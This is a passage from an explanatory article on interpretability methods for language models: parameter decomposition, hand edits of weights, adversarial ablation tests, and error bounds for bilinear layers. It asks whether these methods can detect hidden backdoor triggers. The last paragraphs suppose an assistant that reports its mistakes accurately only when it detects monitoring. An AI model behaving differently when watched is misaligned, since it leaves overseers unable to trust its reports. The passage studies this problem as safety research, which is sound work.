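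This shows that query 316 matters, but it doesn't isolate the query's effect with key 329, because the query also works with other keys. One of them, key 119, responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. With query 316, it directs attention back to earlier punctuation, and the static strength of this pair tends to be highest at longer distances. When the researchers subtracted only the joint contribution of query 316 and key 329 from the attention scores on individual prompts, attention to recent tokens disappeared in all the heads that had a moderate or large amount of it.

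The weights were enough to form the right hypothesis here because the behavior depends on distance. The rotation R_τ is known for every distance, so an analyst can compute the whole curve, apart from its sign, without any text. Punctuation has no comparable known quantity, and the researchers learned from examples that key 119 responds to it. They could only guess why the model carries information forward from earlier punctuation, perhaps to close brackets or keep track of lists, because they hadn't traced how later layers use that information.

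### Changing emoticons by hand

If we have interpreted a component correctly, we should be able to predict what changing it will do. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by predicting "o" after an opening character such as a colon. A rule that applied to every colon wouldn't work, because most colons aren't part of emoticons.

The dataset examples provided a way in. Six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP were active on the first characters of emoticons and had little or no activation elsewhere, including on the same characters in other contexts. The researchers picked one of the six, kept its reading direction v and replaced its writing direction u:

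new subcomponent = −α ô vᵀ

Here ô is the unembedding direction for the token "o", scaled to length one, and α sets the strength of the edit. The direction ô comes straight from the weights, but the minus sign depends on the researchers' observation that v·x is negative when this subcomponent is active on emoticons. The two minus signs cancel, so the edit makes "o" more likely. With a plus sign, it would have made "o" less likely.

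They compared the edit with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a weight matrix. They trained adapters for the same matrix on 10 or 947 examples to predict "o" in the right place and leave other predictions unchanged. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on text from the whole dataset where the subcomponent wasn't causally important.

| Adapter trained on | Side effects near the emoticon | Side effects across the dataset |
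|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | Adapter better | Hand edit better |
| 947 examples | Adapter better | Adapter better |

The hand edit did better than the small adapter on general text, which is some evidence that the subcomponent is specific to emoticons. If it had an important second role, the edit should have disturbed other text more. But the researchers say they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. They also note that the edited layer's new output passes through another layer, which may cause some of the side effects.

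Like the adapters, the hand edit needed data, because it relied on a decomposition of the whole model and on the examples that identified the subcomponent. The adapters, which needed 10 or 947 examples, benefited from the same work, because the researchers selected those examples by looking for tokens on which this subcomponent was causally important. They also measured success on such tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how the edited model completes emoticons that depend on the other five subcomponents.

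Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that editing by hand shows promise when labeled examples are hard to get or when the edit should be interpretable.

### What the vocabulary can supply

The new writing direction in the emoticon edit came from the unembedding, without using any text. Each token has a known vector at the input and output of a language model, so components can get a meaning from the vocabulary in both places.

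Calculating activations on every possible input works best in the first attention layer. The query, key and value matrices there receive only the current token's normalized embedding. The model applies its position encoding to queries and keys after these matrices, so the matrices have exactly 50,277 possible inputs, one per token in the vocabulary. An analyst could calculate the activation of every subcomponent, including its sign, on each input. This wouldn't show which tokens are common or which activations affect the output, and a subcomponent's strongest activation might be on a token that almost never occurs.

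At the other end, the last layer's MLP adds its output directly to the sum that the unembedding takes as input. Comparing a subcomponent's writing direction u with the unembedding directions therefore gives two lists of tokens, one that the subcomponent makes more likely and one that it makes less likely. The weights don't determine which list is which, because uvᵀ equals (−u)(−v)ᵀ. The sign of v·x does, but it depends on the input x, and the last MLP's inputs can't be listed in the same way.

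In the middle layers, the same token can give a subcomponent very different inputs. One subcomponent in the third layer is active mainly on verbs. In the sentence "I'd like to do something like this", its activation is above 12 on the first "like", where its causal importance is 1, but only 2.9 on the second, where its causal importance is 0. Both occurrences have the same embedding, so the difference must come from what earlier layers added. The emoticon subcomponents distinguish one colon from another in the same way.

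An analyst can still use the weights to follow connections between layers. If an earlier subcomponent writes in the direction u and a later one reads from v, the dot product v·u gives the strength of the direct link between them. In principle, a middle-layer subcomponent could get its meaning from first-layer subcomponents that respond to known tokens. But the importance of a link depends on how active the earlier subcomponent is, and most routes pass through nonlinear operations and attention, whose effects change with the input. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore map how information flows through the model by using gradients on a particular prompt to calculate one subcomponent's influence on another. They warn that these values are local and may not represent how the two interact on other text.

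## Can a decomposition be checked beyond the data it was found on?

A parameter decomposition has to pass two checks, only one of which needs data. The first is an arithmetic check that the components and the remainder add up to the original weights. Passing it guarantees that the reassembled network matches the original on every input, but even the spurious decomposition described earlier passes.

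The second check is whether the few components selected for an input are enough to produce the right output. It has to be run on specific inputs, so the result is evidence about those inputs and others like them.

### How well the selected subcomponents reproduce the model

Bushnaq and colleagues ran their decomposed language model on held-out text under several masking rules and measured the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. They also reported the "pretraining compute recovered", which is how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

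| What remains in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
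| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7 percent for the correct token, and a loss of 2.94 to 5.3 percent. Models make most of their progress early and then improve slowly, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large share of training. With only the subcomponents it supposedly needs, the model does about as well as it did an eighth of the way through training.

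Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other method with a published figure of this kind. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, inserted at a single layer of GPT-4, recovered 10 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes both models were trained with about the same compute efficiency.

They describe good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition. A method can also improve some of these scores without revealing more about the model. They write that near-perfect scores on the rows for masks that use importance values directly would have been trivial to get if the training loss had included those masks.

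A harder test uses adversarial masks, which an optimizer finds by searching for damaging ablations. The next table shows the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on 128 held-out passages after different numbers of optimizer steps.

| Optimization steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model does much worse than guessing uniformly. This happens even though the optimizer can only weaken subcomponents that the method classifies as at least partly unnecessary.

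Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, but they haven't settled how much is enough. As a practical standard, they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations someone is likely to perform on the inputs that person cares about. This standard is hard to apply to a hidden trigger, because nobody has the inputs that matter.

### What held-out text tests

Testing a decomposition on held-out text shows whether it has memorized the passages used to find it. The reconstruction loss under random ablations was 0.242 at the end of training and 0.238 in evaluation, so there is no sign of memorization here.

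However, the held-out passages come from the same collection as the others, so they contain new sentences but few new kinds of text. If a trigger never occurs in the Pile, holding out part of the Pile won't reveal it. The score is also an average, so failures on rare tokens barely affect it, as with the training losses.

Researchers can also test a decomposition on the same text under different conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with transcoders that replaced all four of the model's MLPs and were trained to match its final output. They trained some on clean activations from the original model and others on activations that contained errors from transcoders in earlier layers. Those trained on clean activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on clean activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when errors could accumulate. Those trained with accumulating errors did badly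 on clean activations, raising the loss by about 1.6 to 2.2.

The parameter decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under every testing procedure. The best transcoders did better under the conditions they were trained for, but they had partly learned to compensate for those conditions. This is good evidence that the decomposition is less tied than the transcoders to one testing procedure, but it doesn't show that the decomposition is less tied to one kind of text.

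### Six subcomponents that predict "her"

An explanation can pass a behavioral check and still be wrong about the mechanism. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that would preserve the model's prediction of "her" after "The princess lost" when they removed everything else.

Of the six components they found, four carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to the next position. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895. It gives "her" the same probability in "The lady lost her crown" when using the same six at the same positions.

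That looks like a successful explanation. It is short and readable, and it works on a sentence that played no part in finding it.

The researchers then repeated the search, this time requiring the prediction to hold under random and adversarial ablations of everything outside the set. The new set had 150 subcomponents.

| What happens to everything outside the set | Probability of "her" with 6 subcomponents | With 150 subcomponents |
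|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Ablated at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Ablated adversarially | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents can produce "her" if nothing interferes, but some of the real model's other weights promote other words. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six fail to suppress these competing pathways, so an account of how the model arrives at "her" has to include whatever does suppress them. Random ablation doesn't reliably expose the problem. It raised the probability of "her" on the princess sentence but lowered it to 0.275 on the lady sentence. A search that used random ablations but no adversary found 14 subcomponents, and with these the probability also fell below 0.0005 under attack.

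The first row should make an analyst suspicious even without an adversary, because 0.895 is well above the model's own 0.586. The search rewards a high probability for "her", not a match with the original model, so it can discard anything that makes the model less certain. The larger set gives an even higher probability when everything else is removed. Bushnaq and colleagues don't regard that set as complete, since the attack still lowers its prediction to 0.443.

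One could object that the adversarial test is unfair because the search concerns a single sentence and the adversary can tailor its ablations to it. When the researchers evaluate the whole decomposition, they prevent this by making the adversary reuse its choices across many texts. Some of the collapse could therefore come from interference that they wouldn't normally count as a fault.

Their second case study partly answers this objection, because an ordinary ablation of the original model exposes the error there. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with probability 0.547. The researchers found a set of 158 subcomponents for this prediction, including several that write the output of the second layer's attention. They removed those attention subcomponents in three settings.

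| Where they removed them | Probability of ">" afterwards |
|---|---|
| The original model | 0.015 |
| The set of 158, with everything else removed | about 1.000 |
| The set of 158, with everything else ablated adversarially | 0.021 |

The adversarial setting correctly shows that the original model can hardly make the prediction without this attention layer. An analyst who used only the second setting would wrongly conclude that the layer is unnecessary.

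The successful transfer to "lady" is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that the six subcomponents can do the task in isolation on two similar sentences. Concluding that the model does the task the same way would mean inferring a mechanism from matching outputs, and interpretability was supposed to improve on that kind of inference.

### A bound that holds for every input

For a bilinear layer, researchers can check part of an explanation without choosing any inputs. Pearce and colleagues suggest that they "could plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs" from the weights that a circuit leaves out. The paper doesn't give a proof, but one for a single layer and a single output direction takes only a few lines.

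The exact output is the sum of λᵢ(eᵢ·x)² over all the eigenvectors. Suppose an analyst keeps some of them and drops the rest, and no dropped eigenvalue is larger in size than L. Then

size of error = |Σ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)²| ≤ L · Σ (eᵢ·x)² ≤ L · ‖x‖²

where the sums run over the dropped eigenvectors. The last step holds because the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length one, so the squared components of x along them can't add up to more than its squared length.

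The analyst also needs a limit on the length of x. In many language models, normalization supplies one. A normalized vector of 768 numbers has a squared length of 768, whatever the text. If L is 0.01, the error is at most

0.01 × 768 = 7.68

This holds for every input, including a trigger that nobody has thought of. The squared length of an image is also limited. It is at most 784 if the image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1.

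Whether 7.68 is small enough depends on what the analyst wants to show. If the kept eigenvectors give an output of 20 and the analyst only needs to know whether the full output is above 10, the bound is small enough for that input, because the full output must be at least 12.32. But an eigenvector kept for its eigenvalue of 0.5 contributes only 0.5 on an input spread evenly over all 768 directions, and the bound allows the dropped part to be about 15 times as large.

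The typical error may be much smaller than the bound. If half of the dropped eigenvalues are 0.01 and half are −0.01, and inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the error is usually around 0.4. Unlike the bound, that figure depends on an assumption about the inputs.

This layer's eigenvalues alone aren't enough to tighten the bound, because an input of the full length that points exactly along a dropped eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01 produces an error of exactly 7.68. To rule out such an input, one would have to show that the earlier layers can't produce it. Keeping more eigenvectors also lowers the bound, to 0.768 when L is 0.001, but it makes the explanation longer and harder to read.

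Parameter decomposition permits a similar bound on the error from dropping the remainder Δ of one matrix. The error's length is at most the length of the input x times the size of Δ, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a 768 by 768 matrix with the average remainder in the 2026 decomposition, the size of Δ is about 1.2. The length of x is about 27.7, so the error has length at most about 33. For inputs of that length spread evenly in all directions, its length is about 1.2.

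This bound covers only the remainder, not the thousands of subcomponents that the importance network marks as unnecessary on each input, some of which have large weights. Whether the model can do without those on a given input depends on the later layers, and so far researchers have only measured this.

The bound for bilinear layers is also limited in scope. It compares a shortened formula with the full one, so it can't show that an analyst has interpreted the eigenvectors correctly. It also covers only one layer's output along one direction, while most safety claims are about the whole model's behavior.

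### From one layer to a whole network

An error in one layer changes the input to the next. If the second layer should receive x but receives x + e, its output along a direction with interaction matrix Q changes by

2xᵀQe + eᵀQe

Suppose that x has length 27.7, the error e has length 1, and the eigenvalues of Q are at most 0.5 in absolute value. The change can then be as large as 0.5 × (2 × 27.7 + 1), or about 28. The true effect is probably far smaller, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

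Bounds for whole networks usually give each layer a growth factor, which limits how much it can enlarge an error that reaches it. With three layers, errors ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, and growth factors K₂ and K₃ for the last two, the total is at most

K₃K₂ε₁ + K₃ε₂ + ε₃

If each of 12 layers adds an error of 0.1, the total error is about 1.6 with a growth factor of 1.05 and about 410 with a growth factor of 2. A useful guarantee therefore requires proof that the growth factors stay close to 1 on every input.

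*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) contains a theorem of this type, verified by the proof assistant Lean. With measured values for the layers, the total error comes to between about 1 and 17. The paper calls this "an empirical diagnostic, not a worst-case guarantee", because the measurements come from particular inputs. *BlockCert* (2025) also applies a machine-checked theorem to TinyLlama. It measures each block's error on a set of stress prompts and assumes a limit on how much each block can amplify differences. It explicitly doesn't claim a formal guarantee for all inputs of a real language model. Both theorems hold without data, but applying them in these papers relies on measurements from particular inputs.

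Attention makes the problem harder. Ordinary attention uses a softmax, so no interaction matrix describes it exactly. The bilinear version avoids the softmax, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that it is a polynomial of degree five in its input. Doubling the input multiplies the highest-degree part by 32, compared with 4 for a bilinear layer, so a bound based on the input's length grows much faster. In principle, one can write a whole network of such layers as a single tensor, but they note that this tensor can be impractical to build for deep networks. It breaks down into smaller tensors, one per layer, which would be the natural starting point for a bound.

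Other recent work proves statements about a region around chosen inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start with an observation about attention on one input and calculate whether it still holds for every perturbation of that input up to a given size. They can certify, for example, that the tokens receiving the most attention stay the same. Their method handles the softmax, so it applies to ordinary transformers.

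*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does something similar for circuits. It calls a circuit input-robust if its output stays within a set tolerance of the full model's for every input in a ball around each chosen example. The test varies the inputs while holding the rest of the network at fixed values. The adversarial loss in parameter decomposition instead varies the ablations on fixed inputs, so an explanation could pass either test and fail the other.

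*TensorLens* (2026) describes a whole transformer with a tensor computed at one input, and bounds the error of that description at nearby inputs. The error is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the size of the change in the input multiplied by the size of the tensor, which the weights limit. The second is how much the transformer's output changes. This second term makes the bound uninformative about a backdoor. If adding a trigger changes the output drastically, the bound is large, and finding out whether this happens requires running the model on the trigger or proving something else about the model.

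None of these five results limits the error of an explanation of a deep language model on all inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tried them on models from 151 random seeds. A more faithful understanding of the model led to tighter bounds, which supports the idea that mechanistic explanations can help prove guarantees about performance. But small errors without recognizable structure compounded, which they identify as a key obstacle. Dropping eigenvalues could cause the same problem, because errors that are each negligible may add up to a significant error in the worst case.

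### What this adds to behavioral testing

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in 10,000 test conversations. If these are a random sample of the conversations it will have in use, its rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.03 percent. This estimate doesn't apply to conversations unlike the sample, and a rare trigger may occur only in those.

Decomposing the model on the same conversations adds information about which weights produce the harmless answers. If the reconstruction stays accurate under adversarial masks, the analyst understands the tested behavior better, but still has data from only those conversations.

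An explanation helps with new inputs when it makes a testable prediction. In a small example from the bracket study, the parts of the attention that carry information forward from "<" didn't seem to depend on the comma, so Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether the model would also predict a closing bracket directly after "u". It did, though with a probability of only 0.119, but it didn't predict one directly after the comma. The explanation suggested a useful new test, but the researchers still had to run the model to learn where the explanation applied.

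Showing that a mechanism for rare behavior exists is much easier than showing that none does. An analyst who finds a suspicious direction in the weights can construct an input that activates it and check how the model responds, as Pearce and colleagues did with their adversarial masks for digits. One input that triggers the behavior proves that it is possible, whatever the test data contained. Failing to find such a direction is much weaker evidence that the behavior is impossible, because ruling it out requires a bound that holds for every input and is small enough to be informative about the model's final output.

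Claims about a system's goals are even harder to check, because different goals can lead to the same behavior in every test. For example, an assistant that always reports its own mistakes might do so to be accurate, or only because it detects that someone is monitoring it. If the analyst knows which component detects monitoring, ablating that component could distinguish the two explanations and so provide evidence beyond the test results.

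But if all the decomposition data come from monitored conversations, the detector is always active, and the data provide no contrast to show what it responds to. The pronoun case suggests that a small set of components might also reproduce the reports and transfer to new monitored conversations while leaving out the detector entirely. The analyst would then have a readable account of why the assistant is accurate in monitored conversations, but no evidence about what it does in unmonitored ones.
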